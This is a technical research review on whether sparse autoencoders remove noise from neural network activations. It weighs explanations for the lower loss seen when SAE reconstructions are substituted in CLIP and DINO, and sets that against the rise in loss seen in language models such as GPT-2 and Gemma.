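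SAEs and denoisers also treat rare features differently. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there are two features, one with strength 10 on one activation in 10,000 and one with strength 1 on every tenth activation. Leaving out the first adds 0.01 to the average squared error, and leaving out the second adds 0.1, so an SAE with one latent to spare would learn the second. The best denoiser instead keeps the first almost intact when it occurs, because a reading of 10 is very unlikely to be noise, and reduces a reading of 1 for the second to about 0.15.

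Denoising autoencoders, like SAEs, have limited capacity, so they also learn rare features badly. But for SAEs, there is evidence that chance affects how they learn these features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random initializations and finds that the latents that change between runs are concentrated among those that rarely activate.

### Sparse autoencoders that cleaned images

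The best direct evidence that an autoencoder trained only for sparse reconstruction can denoise comes from images. In *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, Evtimova and LeCun (2021) trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on clean MNIST handwritten digits and small greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs. They then added Gaussian noise to test images and passed them through the autoencoders. Their standard autoencoder fixed the length of the dictionary directions. A second version left the lengths free and instead kept the variance of each latent above a threshold.

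All values in the table are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) in decibels, which measure an image's quality by comparing it with the clean original. The scale is logarithmic, so ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error.

| Images and noise level | Noisy image | Its reconstruction, standard | Its reconstruction, variance version | Reconstruction of the clean image (standard / variance version) |
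|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, $\sigma = 1$ | 10.2 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 17.3 / 17.7 |
| Digits, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 6.7 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 17.3 / 17.7 |
| Photograph patches, $\sigma = 1$ | 20.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 / 27.3 |

The reconstructions were closer to the clean images in every case. At $\sigma = 1$, the standard version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.7 on digits and 3.6 on patches. For digits, this noise is as strong as the variation in the pixel values.

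Sparsity is only part of the reason these autoencoders remove noise. The images have 784 pixels, but the codes have only 128 latents for digits and 256 for patches, so the autoencoders couldn't have copied the noise even with every latent active. SAEs with wide dictionaries don't have this bottleneck.

The figures for patches suggest that sparsity did contribute. Projecting onto a fixed set of 256 dimensions would leave 33% of the noise energy. The standard version's remaining error was 28% of the noise energy, and most of this was detail that it also lost on clean patches. Subtracting the error on clean patches leaves about 7% for the noise. This is close to the 9% that the $k/d$ argument predicts for the roughly 70 latents active on a noisy patch (70/784). The 7% is a rough estimate because it uses average PSNRs and treats the lost detail and the remaining noise as independent.

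The variance version did worse than the standard version with almost the same number of active latents. On digits at $\sigma = 1$, the same subtraction leaves about 12% of the noise energy, compared with 2% for the standard version. So how much noise an autoencoder removes depends on the details of its training and encoder as well as the number of active latents.

These autoencoders would also have made slightly noisy images worse. The standard version's error on clean patches equals about 20% of the noise energy in the test. If the added noise had had much less energy than that error, the autoencoder would have removed more detail than noise. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction involves the same trade-off, except that nobody knows how much noise the activations contain.

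More recent work combines the two methods. *SOSAE* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on corrupted inputs. Its codes gave better classification accuracy than those of an ordinary denoising autoencoder, by 2.5 to 6.0% when the corruption set entries to zero and by 4.5 to 5.2% with Gaussian noise. Both autoencoders were trained with noise, so this suggests that sparsity can add to the benefit of denoising training. It doesn't show what sparsity would have achieved alone, and the experiment didn't use activations from a trained network.

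### Sparse activations inside a vision transformer

Another earlier result is closer to the setting of CLIP and DINO because the sparsity is inside the network. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that hidden activations in transformers' MLPs become sparse without a sparsity penalty. On average, an input activated only 3.0% of the hidden neurons in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in a ViT-B/16 vision transformer with ReLU neurons.

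They then enforced sparsity by keeping only the 128 most active of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and trained this version on ImageNet alongside an ordinary one. On clean test images, the two were equally accurate, at 74.83% and 74.85%. On images with added noise, averaged over five levels of severity, the sparse version was better:

| Noise added to the test images | Ordinary transformer | 128 active neurons per MLP |
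|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Impulse (random pixels replaced by extreme values) | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Shot (as in photographs taken in low light) | 38.56% | 40.68% |

The sparse version was also more accurate when the training data contained wrong labels. When Li and colleagues replaced 80% of the labels at random, its accuracy was 30.80%, against 25.35% for the ordinary version.

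These gains fit the idea that limiting the number of active units filters out noise. However, the limit was in place throughout training, so the network's other weights could adapt to it, which they can't do when an SAE is inserted into a finished model. The limit also applied to individual neurons rather than to features in a learned dictionary.

For CLIP and DINO, the figures for clean images are the most relevant, since the reported falls in loss occurred without added noise. On clean images, sparsity did not improve accuracy, even though the network had been trained with it.

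### Activations have no clean copy

In these image experiments, the researchers added the noise themselves, so they could compare the denoised image with the original. A trained network's activations have no noise-free original to compare against. If features interfere with one another in superposition, they do so even when the input image has no noise, and the network never computes the activation it would have had without interference.

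Adding noise to an image creates a noisy activation with a clean counterpart, the activation for the undamaged image. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) uses this design with speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Restoring 64 neurons in the model's first MLP to their values for the clean image raised the paper's correlation measure by 0.123. So noise from the input can reach the activations, and removing it there can help. But the result is only weak evidence about noise that the network creates itself, because the "clean" activation still contains that noise.

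Tweedie's formula partly makes up for the missing target because it needs only the density of the noisy data. In the one-dimensional example, someone who has only the noisy values, with variance 5, can add a little extra noise of variance 0.1 and train an autoencoder to recover the values they started with. The autoencoder learns to multiply its input by $5/5.1$, or 0.980, which shifts an input $x$ by $-0.0196x$. The original noise had ten times the variance of the extra noise, so they multiply the shift by ten. Adding this larger shift to $x$ gives $0.804x$, which is almost exactly the best possible correction, even though the training used no clean values.

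The method is hard to apply to real activations because nobody knows the variance of the noise already present, so the right size for the shift is unknown. The formula also assumes Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction and independent of the signal. But interference depends on which features are active and would lie along feature directions, so the shift might also point the wrong way.

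A denoising autoencoder trained on a model's activations would be a useful comparison for an SAE. If the SAE removes roughly Gaussian noise, the change it makes to an activation, $\hat{x} - x$, should point in a similar direction to the change the denoiser makes. Researchers could also move activations a small distance in the direction of the denoiser's change and see whether the model's loss falls.

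No published experiment of this kind seems to exist. In the nearest one, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues corrupted the text instead of the activations. They replaced 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis, ran the altered text through Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They did this to reduce absorption, a fault in which a latent for a specific feature activates in place of the latent for a more general feature. With 20 active latents, their absorption score (higher is better) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma.

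Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained the SAE to reconstruct the activation it received, which came from the damaged text. A denoising autoencoder in Vincent and colleagues' sense would instead compare its output with the activation from the intact text. Damaging the text had a small, mixed effect on reconstruction. On Pythia, explained variance fell from 72.2% to 71.3% with 20 active latents and rose from 87.8% to 88.8% with 160. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't report downstream loss.

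*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) also trains SAEs on activations from corrupted text, because it studies diffusion language models, which write by starting from masked or scrambled text and restoring it over many steps. Their activations depend on how much of the text is still corrupted. The paper's TopK SAEs were trained on activations from all stages of this process, and their latents' activations varied by less than 15% between noise levels. This suggests stable features, but doesn't show that the reconstructions are cleaner than the original activations.

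An experiment that separates sparsity from denoising would need at least three autoencoders on the same layer: an ordinary TopK SAE, the same SAE trained to recover activations from copies with added noise, and a denoising autoencoder with no limit on active latents. CLIP's class token at layer 11 would be an obvious place to start. If the non-sparse autoencoder also lowered CLIP's loss there, the reduction wouldn't depend on a sparse code. If only the two SAEs lowered it, removing Gaussian noise would be an unlikely cause.

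## Other explanations for the lower loss in vision models

### Fitting the SAE to ImageNet

Fry both trained his SAE and measured the loss on ImageNet, but OpenAI had trained CLIP on a far broader collection of images. A commenter on Fry's post suggested that this mismatch explains the lower loss. CLIP needs features for whatever internet captions mention, while the test only involves sorting images into 1,000 classes. An SAE trained on ImageNet learns the directions along which activations vary on those images, so its reconstruction error probably contains many features that are useful only on other images. If so, the SAE discards real information about the image that is irrelevant to the test, rather than noise.

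An irrelevant feature does harm only if it raises the scores of some classes relative to others. Suppose a photograph of a beagle in a Paris street has a similarity of 0.290 with the caption for "beagle" and 0.285 with the caption for "French bulldog", partly because of the French setting. With CLIP's scaling factor $s$ at 100, the loss from these two classes is 0.47. If the SAE drops the French setting and the second similarity falls to 0.275, the loss falls to 0.20. CLIP has features like this. In their steering paper, Joseph and colleagues found latents for land and water backgrounds and for text in images, which can mislead a classifier.

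The domain explanation also fits how quickly the loss fell in Fry's experiment, where 40,000 images were enough. ImageNet is a narrow dataset, with 118 classes of dogs, and Fry suspected that a fairly small number of features could reconstruct most of CLIP's activations on it. An SAE could learn the most common of these features quickly.

However, Fry's SAE kept many features that don't help classify ImageNet images, such as France, the 1950s, Harry Potter and pixelated images. An SAE is trained without the labels, so it drops features that vary little on ImageNet, whether or not the classes depend on them. The domain explanation therefore only works if some features are too rare or weak on ImageNet to get a latent but still strong enough to disturb CLIP's predictions. There may be many of these, since the SAE left 14% of the variance unexplained.

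Fry also tried to name his latents by comparing their directions with the embeddings of the ImageNet captions. The closest captions described the latents poorly, which would be surprising if the SAE had mainly kept the information needed for ImageNet's classes. He spent less than a day on this, so the failure may be due only to the method.

The later accuracy tests by Chatzoudis and colleagues are more of a problem for the domain explanation. They trained each SAE on the dataset they tested it on, so dropping irrelevant features should have helped, but accuracy fell. The training sets were small, so this result is not decisive.

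DINO is even harder to explain this way. PromptLayer's *dino-vitb16*, a catalogue page for the base model with 16-pixel patches, lists ImageNet as the training data. If Joseph and colleagues used this version, DINO had no broader dataset to learn other features from. DINO was trained without labels, so it may represent details of ImageNet images that don't help to classify them. But the SAE is also trained without labels, so there is no reason to expect it to discard those details in particular.

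To separate the domain explanation from denoising, researchers could train one SAE on ImageNet and another on a broad collection of captioned images, then test each on both kinds of data. If the SAEs remove noise and are equally good, the loss should fall in all four combinations. If they remove features that ImageNet doesn't need, the SAE trained on ImageNet should lower the loss on ImageNet but raise it on the broad collection, and the other SAE should lower the loss little or not at all on either.

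Fry wanted to repeat his work on LAION-400M, a large public set of images with captions, but the dataset was unavailable at the time. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* now describes suitable SAEs. It covers eight TopK SAEs with 32 active latents, each trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images in LAION-2B, a larger set of the same kind. These SAEs are for a version of CLIP ViT-Large that was also trained on LAION-2B, so comparing them with ImageNet SAEs would require training new ImageNet SAEs for that model. They also cover all 257 tokens of an image, while Fry's covered only the class token.

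### Random error and similar classes

Fry agreed with the commenter but proposed a different mechanism. He said CLIP may struggle to tell apart ImageNet's many breeds of dog and species of primate, and that its activations for them are probably crowded into a small part of the space. In his view, the SAE adds some random error that pushes these activations apart, which lowers the loss on average. He called the argument "very hand-wavy".

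Pushing images apart isn't enough to lower the loss, because each image also has to move closer to its own caption, and a random push is as likely to move it closer to a wrong one. Suppose CLIP gives two breeds equal scores, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If a random error changes the difference between the scores (after multiplying by $s$) by 1 in either direction, the loss becomes 0.31 half the time and 1.31 the other half, for an average of 0.81, which is higher than before. In general, cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so random changes that average to zero can't lower its expected value.

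Fry's data on individual latents also suggest the opposite. His dog latents tended to respond to many breeds at once. He took this as a sign that CLIP's activations for the breeds are close together, but an SAE built from such latents would probably make those activations even more alike.

Random error could lower the loss by making an overconfident model less confident. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so an error perpendicular to the embedding and the captions reduces all the similarities by the same proportion. An error 0.3 times as long as the embedding would reduce them by about 4%, which would make the model less confident in all its answers, just as lowering $s$ from 100 to 96 would. Adding random errors of the same size as the SAE's to the original activations would show whether this happens.

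### A missing scaling factor

In Prisma, the intact CLIP's loss is very close to $\ln 1000$, the loss of a uniform guess. This may be because the evaluation left out the scaling factor $s$, which is about 100 in the released models.

The loss after zeroing the residual stream at the last layer suggests the same thing. With its activation zeroed, CLIP gives every image the same embedding, but this embedding would still be closer to some captions than to others. If its similarities with the captions had a standard deviation of 0.02, a scaling factor of 100 would give a loss of roughly 8.9. Without the factor, the loss would be within 0.001 of $\ln 1000$, as it is in Prisma's tables. The steering paper by Joseph and colleagues also defines the similarity between an image and a caption as a plain cosine, but this is only weak support because the scaling factor is normally applied later.

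Leaving out $s$ doesn't change which class gets the highest score, but it can reverse the sign of a change in loss. In this invented example, substitution slightly lowers the similarities for 998 unrelated classes but puts one wrong class ahead of the correct one:

| | Correct class | Closest rival | Each of the 998 others | Loss without $s$ | Loss with $s = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 6.758 | 0.13 |
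| Reconstruction | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.145 | 6.753 | 1.31 |

Without the scaling factor, the loss falls by 0.005, about the same as the largest fall in Prisma's class-token results, but with the factor included, the loss rises tenfold and CLIP gives the wrong answer. Without scaling, every class has a probability close to 0.1%, so the 0.03 gain in the rival's score adds only about 0.00003 to the loss. The scores of the other 998 classes each drop by 0.005, which lowers the loss by far more.

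For similarities this small, the unscaled loss is approximately

$$-\log p(c) \;\approx\; \ln 1000 - (a_c - \bar{a})$$

where $a_c$ is the image's similarity with the correct caption and $\bar{a}$ is its average similarity with all 1,000 captions. The loss therefore measures how far the correct caption stands above the average one, and the closest rivals hardly matter. If the evaluation did omit $s$, this margin was about 0.146 for the intact model and 0.150 with the TopK SAE at layer 11, an increase of 3%.

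An SAE could increase the margin by 3% without bringing the embedding any closer to the right answer. Suppose it removes a part of the embedding that is perpendicular to all the captions. Scaling the shortened embedding back to length 1 then stretches what remains. To gain 3%, the removed part would need to be only about 6% of the embedding's squared length. All the similarities would grow by the same factor, so every image would keep its predicted class.

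That part of the embedding could be noise, but it could equally be real features that the captions don't mention. So even if the small fall at layer 11 is genuine, the unscaled loss can't show whether denoising or the domain explanation accounts for it.

Anyone with Prisma's public code and SAEs could settle the question by checking whether the evaluation applies $s$ and, if it doesn't, repeating it with $s$ included. Fry's result doesn't have this problem, since he used CLIP's original training loss, which includes $s$. The DINO results show no sign of it either, since the intact model's loss of about 1.885 corresponds to a typical probability of 15% for the correct class, far above the 0.1% of a uniform guess.

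### Changes in length

Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, and that can change a model's output even if their direction is right. Each layer of these transformers reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, which has the same scale however long the stream is, and adds its result to the stream itself. If the SAE returns $\alpha x$ instead of $x$, the next component $F$ computes the same result as before, but the updated stream is

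$$\alpha x + F(\text{norm}(x))$$

Scaling the stream by an $\alpha$ below 1 gives the next contribution more weight relative to what is already in the stream. For example, if the stream has length 10 and the next contribution is perpendicular to it with length 5, shrinking the stream by 10% turns their sum by about 2.5 degrees. The added weight might lower the loss if the later layers are unusually useful on the test images.

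TopK SAEs also shrink activations, even though they have no L1 penalty. When an SAE minimises squared error, its reconstruction error is on average uncorrelated with its reconstruction, so the reconstructions have less variance than the original activations by the amount the SAE fails to explain. The layer 11 SAE explained 84% of the variance, so its reconstructions should typically be $\sqrt{0.84}$, or about 92%, as far from the mean activation as the originals.

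However, a change in length alone can't explain the drop in loss at layer 11, because CLIP normalises the class token immediately afterwards. The drop in loss for the class token also grows towards the end of the network, while a change in length should matter less when fewer layers remain to add to the residual stream.

DINO's results don't fit the shrinkage explanation well either. The SAE at layer 7 explained 98% of the variance, so it should have pulled activations about 1% closer to their mean. The SAE at layer 8 explained 90%, so it should have pulled them about 5% closer. The L1 penalty would add to both figures. If shrinking the activations helped DINO, the loss should have fallen more at layer 8, but it rose there and fell at layer 7.

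Normalisation undoes a change in an embedding's length, but not shrinkage towards the mean, which makes the embeddings of different images more alike. If Prisma's losses are unscaled, shrinkage should have raised them. ImageNet has about the same number of images in each class, so the part of the embedding that all images share adds nothing to the average margin of the correct caption. It favours the same classes on every image, including images of other classes. The margin comes from the part that differs between images, and shrinking that part reduces the margin. So for the margin to grow at layer 11, the SAE must have discarded something selectively.

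Chatzoudis and colleagues multiplied the latents by 1.5 and saw accuracy on CIFAR-100 rise above the intact model's. This scaling pushes embeddings away from the decoder's bias, while an SAE's shrinkage pulls them towards it, so the result suggests that shrinkage at the last layer can hurt performance.

Researchers can test the effect of length by stretching each reconstruction to the length of the original activation before substituting it. They can also shorten the original activation to the length of the reconstruction without changing its direction. If the shortened original lowers the loss as much as the reconstruction does, the SAE's choice of features doesn't explain the drop. Researchers have run this kind of norm control on GPT-2, but apparently not on CLIP or DINO.

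### Lower confidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. Making an overconfident model less certain can lower its loss, even if it gets no more answers right. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, is correct on 70% of images and always gives its answer a probability of 95%. Its average loss is 0.93. If an SAE reduces that probability to 80% on every image, the loss falls to 0.64 and the accuracy is still 70%.

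In Fry's experiment, the SAE's dog latents mixed many breeds, so a reconstruction made from them might have left CLIP less confident about a dog's breed. If CLIP had been overconfident, this would lower the contrastive loss even though the SAE had removed useful information.

Fry's use of identical captions for images of the same class gives the SAE another way to lower the loss. Half of the contrastive loss measures how well the model matches each caption to its image in the batch. If a batch contains two beagles, their captions are identical, and the loss is lowest when the model gives each photograph a probability of 50%. CLIP will usually match the caption to one of them slightly better. With a difference of 0.02 in similarity and $s$ at 100, the average loss for the two captions is 1.13, counting only those two images. If the SAE removes the differences between the two beagles, the loss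 falls to 0.69.

In a batch of 128 images drawn evenly from the 1,000 classes, about 12% of images would share a class with another. Removing a difference of this size for each of these images would lower the whole contrastive loss by about 0.03. That is a quarter of the 0.12 that Fry measured, though larger batches would contain more duplicates. The gain would come entirely from the way he set up the test, because when a batch contains two beagles, the choice of which one counts as correct is arbitrary.

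Lower confidence is an unlikely explanation for Prisma's CLIP results. If the evaluation left out the scaling factor, the intact model was extremely underconfident, and lowering its confidence further would have raised its loss. A slight increase in confidence would instead produce small falls in loss like those observed. DINO's loss of 1.885 is consistent with either overconfidence or underconfidence.

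The standard way to remove differences in confidence is temperature scaling. Researchers divide all of a model's scores by a single number $T$, chosen to minimise the loss on a separate set of images. Here they would fit one $T$ for the intact model and another for the model with the SAE:

$$L_{\text{cal}} = \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(z_{c'}/T)}\right]$$

In this formula, $z_c$ is the score for the correct class. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of the scores, so accuracy stays the same. If the SAE's advantage disappears after this adjustment, it came from a change in confidence. For CLIP, the adjustment would also fix the problem with $s$, because fitting $T$ amounts to choosing a new scaling factor.

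An advantage that remains after temperature scaling could still come from something other than denoising. For instance, the SAE might correct the model's overall bias toward certain classes, which temperature scaling can't do because it divides every logit by the same number.

### Selection

Researchers who train many SAEs will find a few that lower the loss by chance, and these are likely to attract attention because SAEs normally raise the loss a little. Nineteen of the roughly 80 SAEs and transcoders in Prisma's comparison lowered the loss. Focusing on only the best would exaggerate the effect even if the average change were zero.

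The pattern in CLIP is too regular for luck to be the whole explanation. With the TopK class-token SAEs, the loss falls only in the last five of twelve layers. If five falls were distributed at random among the layers, they would all land there 1 time in 792. With the MLP-output SAEs, the loss falls in the same five layers. The true odds are less extreme because the results aren't independent: neighbouring layers have similar activations, and the test images are presumably the same throughout. But a systematic cause still seems much more likely than luck, though it needn't be the removal of noise.

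DINO's falls are less regular, so chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out there.

Fry tested only one layer, which he chose because he hoped to find abstract concepts there. He also wrote that he hardly needed to adjust the training settings, so he had little opportunity to select for a low loss. Any selection probably happened afterwards, when the unexpected result drew interest that an ordinary one would not have.

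The remedy is to choose the layer and settings on one set of images and report the loss on another, using several SAEs trained from different seeds.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Most of these tests take little compute because they reuse existing models and SAEs. Three of the controls in the table below need more explanation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Keeping the components along the first few hundred directions and replacing the rest with their averages gives an approximation that isn't sparse, since every activation uses the same directions. PCA can also remove noise if the noise is spread over all directions and the signal isn't. If a PCA approximation with the same squared error as the SAE's lowers CLIP's loss as much, removing noise could still explain the drop, but the sparse code would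 be unnecessary. This outcome wouldn't be surprising, given how early the loss fell in Fry's training run.

A sweep over $k$ means training TopK SAEs that differ only in the number of active latents. If denoising is responsible, the loss should be high when $k$ is too small to represent the useful features, fall below the intact model's loss as $k$ grows, and then return to the intact level as the SAE becomes able to copy the noise. Removing irrelevant features would give a similar curve, so a sweep can't distinguish them from noise. But if the loss were lowest with only one or two active latents, the gain would be very unlikely to come from carefully separating signal from noise.

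Retraining the classifier tests whether the SAE only compensates for a classifier poorly suited to ImageNet. Researchers would train one linear classifier on the original activations and another on the reconstructions, using the same labelled images, then compare the two classifiers on new images. With unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, the reconstructions couldn't give better results than the originals, because a reconstruction contains no extra information about the image. A linear classifier trained on limited data might still do better on the reconstructions if they contain less noise or fewer irrelevant features.

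| Control | What the result would show | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as well as loss | A lower loss with unchanged accuracy would point to confidence or scale | Not for Fry's or Prisma's SAEs. Chatzoudis and colleagues found lower accuracy with their own CLIP SAEs |
| CLIP's loss with $s$ restored and a fitted temperature | Whether Prisma's falls survive on CLIP's proper scale and after correcting for confidence | No known result |
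| An SAE trained on broad data, tested on ImageNet | A fall on ImageNet would count against the domain explanation | Such SAEs exist for a LAION-trained CLIP, but no loss comparison with ImageNet SAEs is known |
| PCA at equal squared error | An equal fall would mean that sparsity isn't needed | No known result |
| Random error of the same size as the SAE's | A fall would support Fry's explanation, through lower confidence | No known result |
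| Reconstructions stretched to the original length | A fall that disappears would point to rescaling | For GPT-2, but apparently not for CLIP or DINO |
| A sweep over $k$, with several seeds | A lowest point at a moderate $k$ would fit the removal of noise or irrelevant features | Not for CLIP's class token, where Prisma used only $k = 64$ |
| A classifier retrained on reconstructions | A better result than retraining on the originals would mean the reconstructions are easier to learn from | Not for the SAEs that lowered the loss |

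## What happens to the loss in language models

In language models, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction almost always raises the loss. Researchers have trained far more SAEs on language models than on vision models, so if sparse reconstruction generally removed harmful noise, they should have seen it lower the loss in language models by now.

### The size of the rise

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) trained SAEs with 64 active latents at layer 12 of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they compared a standard TopK SAE with an end-to-end SAE, which is trained to match the model's outputs.

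| Model and SAE | Intact loss | Loss with the SAE | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, standard | 2.476 | about 2.60 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, end-to-end | 2.476 | about 2.57 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, standard | 2.548 | above 2.73 | more than 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end | 2.548 | about 2.67 | 0.12 |

For Gemma, a rise of 0.12 means that the typical probability of the actual next token drops from 8.4% to 7.4%. This drop matters because language models improve slowly with more training. If ten times the compute lowers a model's loss by 0.3, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.12 makes the model equivalent to one trained with only 40% of the compute. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of conversion to get their figure for GPT-4.

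More recent SAE collections cover larger and newer models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of their SAEs with an extra penalty on the KL divergence from the intact model's output. This penalty trains an SAE to preserve that output, so it gives no reason to expect a loss below the intact model's.

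The loss rises quickly when several SAEs are inserted at once. Chen and colleagues inserted public SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, spread across its layers. The loss was 2.60 with one SAE, 3.55 with three and 11.00 with fifteen, which is close to the loss of a uniform guess over Llama's vocabulary (about 11.8). If SAEs worked like the error-correction layers in Hänni and colleagues' design, adding more of them should do little harm. The test isn't entirely fair, though, because every SAE after the first receives activations altered by earlier SAEs, which it wasn't trained on.

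### A lower loss that was a plotting error

In 2024, Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom tested Bloom's public SAEs for GPT-2 small. A reader noticed that one of their plots showed a lower loss with the SAE than without it, but this was due to a bug in the plotting script, which they fixed. Bloom had trained the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and on longer texts the reconstructions got much worse and the model's loss rose sharply, especially with SAEs in the early layers.

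Anders and Bloom also tried 1,000 passages from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model has to predict a passage's last word. The intact GPT-2 small got 26.6% right. Substituting the SAE's reconstructions in the early layers barely changed this accuracy, while substituting them in the late layers lowered it noticeably. On some passages the SAE raised the probability of the right word, and the model with the SAE occasionally got a word right that the intact model had missed.

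Cases like these are not evidence of denoising, because almost any disturbance makes some predictions better and others worse. Only an improvement on average would suggest that the SAE had removed something harmful. Nobody seems to have confirmed that an ordinary SAE has lowered a language model's average next-token loss.

### Comparing the error with random noise

An SAE can remove some noise and still raise the loss, if it also discards useful features and this does more harm than removing the noise does good. A rise in loss therefore doesn't show what the SAE has discarded. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, examined the error itself by comparing it with random vectors of the same length.

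He used Bloom's SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and two million tokens of text, in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For each activation, he measured the distance to its reconstruction, picked a random point at the same distance from the activation, and substituted that point instead. He then measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after each substitution, along with several controls:

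| What replaced the activation | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|
| The SAE's reconstruction | Large |
| The reconstruction, rescaled to the original length | Slightly larger |
| A random point at the same distance | Much smaller |
| A random vector at the same angle to the original | About the same as for the random point |
| The original activation, rescaled to the reconstruction's length | Almost none |

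The reconstruction changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. The last control rules out the reconstruction's shorter length as the cause, so the difference must come from the direction of the error.

For a small change $\delta$ to the activation, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's output is to changes in each direction. A random change of length $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions gives an average KL divergence of about $\varepsilon^2 \operatorname{tr}(F)/(2d)$, where $\operatorname{tr}(F)/d$ is the average sensitivity. A ratio of 4.5 therefore means that the SAE's errors lie in directions about 4.5 times as sensitive as the average, if the errors are small enough for the approximation to hold.

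Gurnee's results for the residual stream rule out the possibility that the SAE discarded only noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If it had, its error would be a random vector, and the ratio would be close to 1. He also measured the loss, which rose about two to four times as much with the reconstruction as with the random point.

For SAEs trained on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Evenly spread noise could make up more of the error there. But the change in length also explained more of the difference, and replacing one component's output disturbs the model much less than replacing the whole residual stream.

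Gurnee checked whether the gap came from errors adding up across many tokens, since an SAE may make similar mistakes on each token while random errors tend to cancel. He replaced the activation of only the 32nd token in each passage and measured the output there and at the tokens that followed. The reconstruction still changed the output at that token more than twice as much as the random point did. The same was true at the next token in every layer but the last.

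The gap varied a lot from token to token. When he drew 500 random points for each of several tokens, some reconstructions had about the same effect as a typical random point, while others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap in one layer tended to have one in other layers too. Across all tokens, the gap had almost no correlation with frequency. The tokens with the largest gaps looked rare, but this was probably an artefact of averaging over few examples.

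### Is a random vector a fair comparison?

Gurnee offered one reason his comparison might be unfair. Activations don't vary equally in all directions, and the model may ignore many directions in which they hardly vary. Part of a random vector's length lies in those ignored directions, while an SAE's error probably lies mostly in directions where activations vary more. If GPT-2 used some dimensions equally and ignored the rest, a ratio of 2.2 would mean it used about 350 of the 768, and a ratio of 4.5 would mean about 170.

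A commenter on Gurnee's post proposed a different explanation, in which the network filters out interference by treating weak readings as zero. A random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions changes the reading along any one direction by about 0.04, so the filter can remove most of its effect. An error of the same length along a single feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 1, and the network computes with the wrong value. On this view, a large effect of the SAE's error on the output is a sign that the SAE has found directions the model uses.

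Gurnee thought the argument made sense but that the full explanation was more complicated. If the argument explained everything, nearly every reconstruction should have had an unusually large effect, and many didn't. Other commenters suggested that the SAEs leave some features out entirely, which would also produce errors along feature directions. Another ran a similar comparison on the attention output of GPT-2's first layer and found that random changes there had a larger effect than the SAE's error.

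If the filtering explanation is right, removing random noise with an SAE does little to lower the loss, while the SAE's own errors lie along directions the network responds to. An SAE could therefore remove a lot of noise and still raise the loss.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for such a filter in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They gradually moved a real activation at layer 1 of GPT-2 small in a fixed direction and measured how far the activation after the final layer shifted. The shift was small at first, then increased sharply. The initial flat stretch, called an activation plateau, was more pronounced around real activations than around random points with the same mean and covariance, which suggests that the model corrects small errors in the activations it normally produces.

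They also built artificial activations from SAE latents. The plateaus around these were weaker than those around real activations, even when the latents matched those of a real activation in how often they were active and in the angles between them. This counts against the idea that an activation is simply a sparse sum of latents plus noise, because artificial sums should then have plateaus at least as strong. Reconstruction error explained very little of the difference, so the artificial activations seem to have lacked some relationship between latents that real activations have.

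In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated Gurnee's comparison with better baselines. For the first, they took the difference between two activations from elsewhere in the text and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. For the second, they did the same with two artificial activations that had the same covariance as real ones. Both baselines concentrate the change in directions where activations vary.

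Compared with these baselines, the SAE's error no longer looked unusual. At layer 6, it had nearly the same effect on the output as the artificial baseline across a range of sparsity levels. The results at other layers varied considerably, and the researchers did not explain why.

So the SAE's errors aren't especially harmful for their size and the space they lie in, but this doesn't support denoising either. At layer 6, the error had the same effect as a difference between activations, as if the SAE had dropped an arbitrary part of the activation's ordinary content. If much of the error were evenly spread noise, its effect should have fallen between that and the effect of a random vector. Noise along feature directions could give the same result as dropped content, so the test only counts against evenly spread noise.

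Lee and Heimersheim also rescaled each SAE's errors to a range of lengths. Among standard SAEs, errors from sparser ones changed the model's output more at every length. This may be because an SAE with fewer active latents has to discard features that the model uses, in addition to the weak, unimportant variation that makes up most of what other SAEs discard.

### Removing only part of the error

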